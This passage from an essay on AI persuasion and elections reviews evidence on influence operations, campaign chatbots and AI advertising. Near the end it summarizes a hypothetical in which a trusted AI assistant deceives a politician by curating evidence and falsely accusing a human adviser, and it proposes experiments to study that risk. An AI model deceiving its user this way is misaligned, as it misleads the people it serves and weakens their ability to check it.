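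That is good evidence that these five operations failed to attract an audience, but it is old and covers only operations that OpenAI caught. An operation that attracts little notice may be useless or well hidden, and a list of discovered operations can't show how common well-hidden ones are. The Breakout Scale also doesn't measure persuasion, since a false story can spread widely among people who already believe it, or reach only a few hundred people and convince many of them.

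Tadepalli also mentions that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that the chip company Nvidia should be allowed to sell to China. He doubts that a nameless account posting stock phrases has ever changed anyone's mind. He may well be right about these accounts, but casual observers will tend to miss more convincing fake accounts because they mistake them for real people.

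Social media companies know which accounts saw a post, so after removing an influence operation they could publish how many real users it reached and how many of them replied or shared it. To estimate persuasion, they could also show the removed posts to consenting users in an experiment and combine the results with the exposure data.

### Why so little influence is visible

Tadepalli argues that models' superhuman results in studies have not led to real-world influence. If they had, he writes, campaigns and intelligence agencies would be visibly succeeding with the technology, since anyone can buy it. He attributes the gap to studies testing persuasion in "easy mode". Participants volunteer their attention, probably don't hold their views very strongly, and trust the AI by default, while real persuaders face people who would rather be doing something else.

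Simon reaches a similar but more cautious conclusion. He considers being persuasive the "easy" part, getting someone's attention harder, and changing a view they already hold harder still. He adds that these difficulties limit good uses as well as bad ones. For example, a health service whose chatbot could talk people out of smoking would still have to get smokers to talk to it.

The reply rates and Tappin's argument about exposure support what both of them say about attention. Tadepalli goes further and says AI persuasion didn't work in the midterms, but his evidence for that is weaker.

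He reports that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, that Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending, and that Republicans lost badly. Polls also underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races, whereas a successful late push by the bigger spenders should have helped Republicans beat their polls. But an advertisement made with AI is still a static message, so its failure is only weak evidence about conversations. Any effect the advertisements had before the last polls would already have shown up in them. The chatbots in Wisconsin and West Virginia, like Vector's, were used on the Democratic side, so it isn't clear which party chatbots should have helped.

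Four objections could explain why persuasive conversations haven't led to visible influence, and most of them can be tested.

**The effects may be too small to see in election totals.** If Vector's 35,000 conversations each had Chen and colleagues' assumed effect, they would have changed about 1,750 votes, spread over several races. A four-point polling error in a single race with 300,000 voters amounts to 12,000 votes. Election results can therefore rule out effects large enough to swing whole states, but not effects the size of those found in experiments. Randomizing among people who reply, as described above, would show whether a chatbot works as well in real use as it does in experiments.

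**Campaigns may have adopted the technology too slowly.** Convos worked for 10 campaigns in 2025 and was aiming for more than 100 in 2026. By July it had about half that number. Katie Harbath, a political technology consultant, told CBS News that campaigns still seemed to be experimenting. Slow adoption can explain a small total effect but not a small effect per conversation, which a trial within one campaign could measure now. Wider use might not add much. Jessica Alter, who runs a group that helps Democrats with technology, says in KERA News that political texts worked until campaigns overused them. Chatbots could also become less effective with overuse, and vendors could help show whether this is happening by publishing their reply rates for each election.

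**Experiments and general impressions may both be poor measures of AI persuasion.** Linch thinks we understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity. He counts relationship-building, mass persuasion and inventing new ideologies as persuasion, and on that definition he places current models somewhere between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional. This is well below what the contests with expert debaters suggest, partly because typed debates test only a narrow part of the skill. He also gives more weight to his general impression of the world than to the experiments. That impression is hard to check because most persuasion, by people or AI, leaves no record to count.

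**AI might influence a few important people instead of many voters.** *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an essay about future systems, describes an imagined politician whose AI assistant has given excellent advice for months. The assistant also summarizes the politician's mail, helps write the reports that reach the office and chooses which counterarguments to show. It then falsely claims that a longtime human adviser is working against the politician. The politician has no particular reason to doubt this claim more than the assistant's earlier ones, which were surprising but true.

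This would avoid both obstacles Simon describes. The assistant already has the politician's attention, and it can mislead mostly by choosing which evidence to show. Such deception would not show up in reply rates or election results. The essay's evidence is about adoption. For example, the US defense secretary announced in January 2026 that the Pentagon would run Grok and Google's AI on its network. That shows that officials will be exposed to such systems, but not that anyone has been misled. The author also assumes a very capable model that is trying to deceive people, and perhaps colluding with other models.

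Parts of the scenario could be tested without deceiving anyone in office. Researchers could have legislative staff volunteers work with an accurate assistant for several weeks, then give a random subset of them a briefing that omits the main evidence against its conclusion. If staff who had relied on the assistant for weeks caught the omission less often than staff who were new to it, that would support the essay's claim that a good record makes people stop checking. Researchers could also test whether a second, independent assistant helps people notice what the first one left out.
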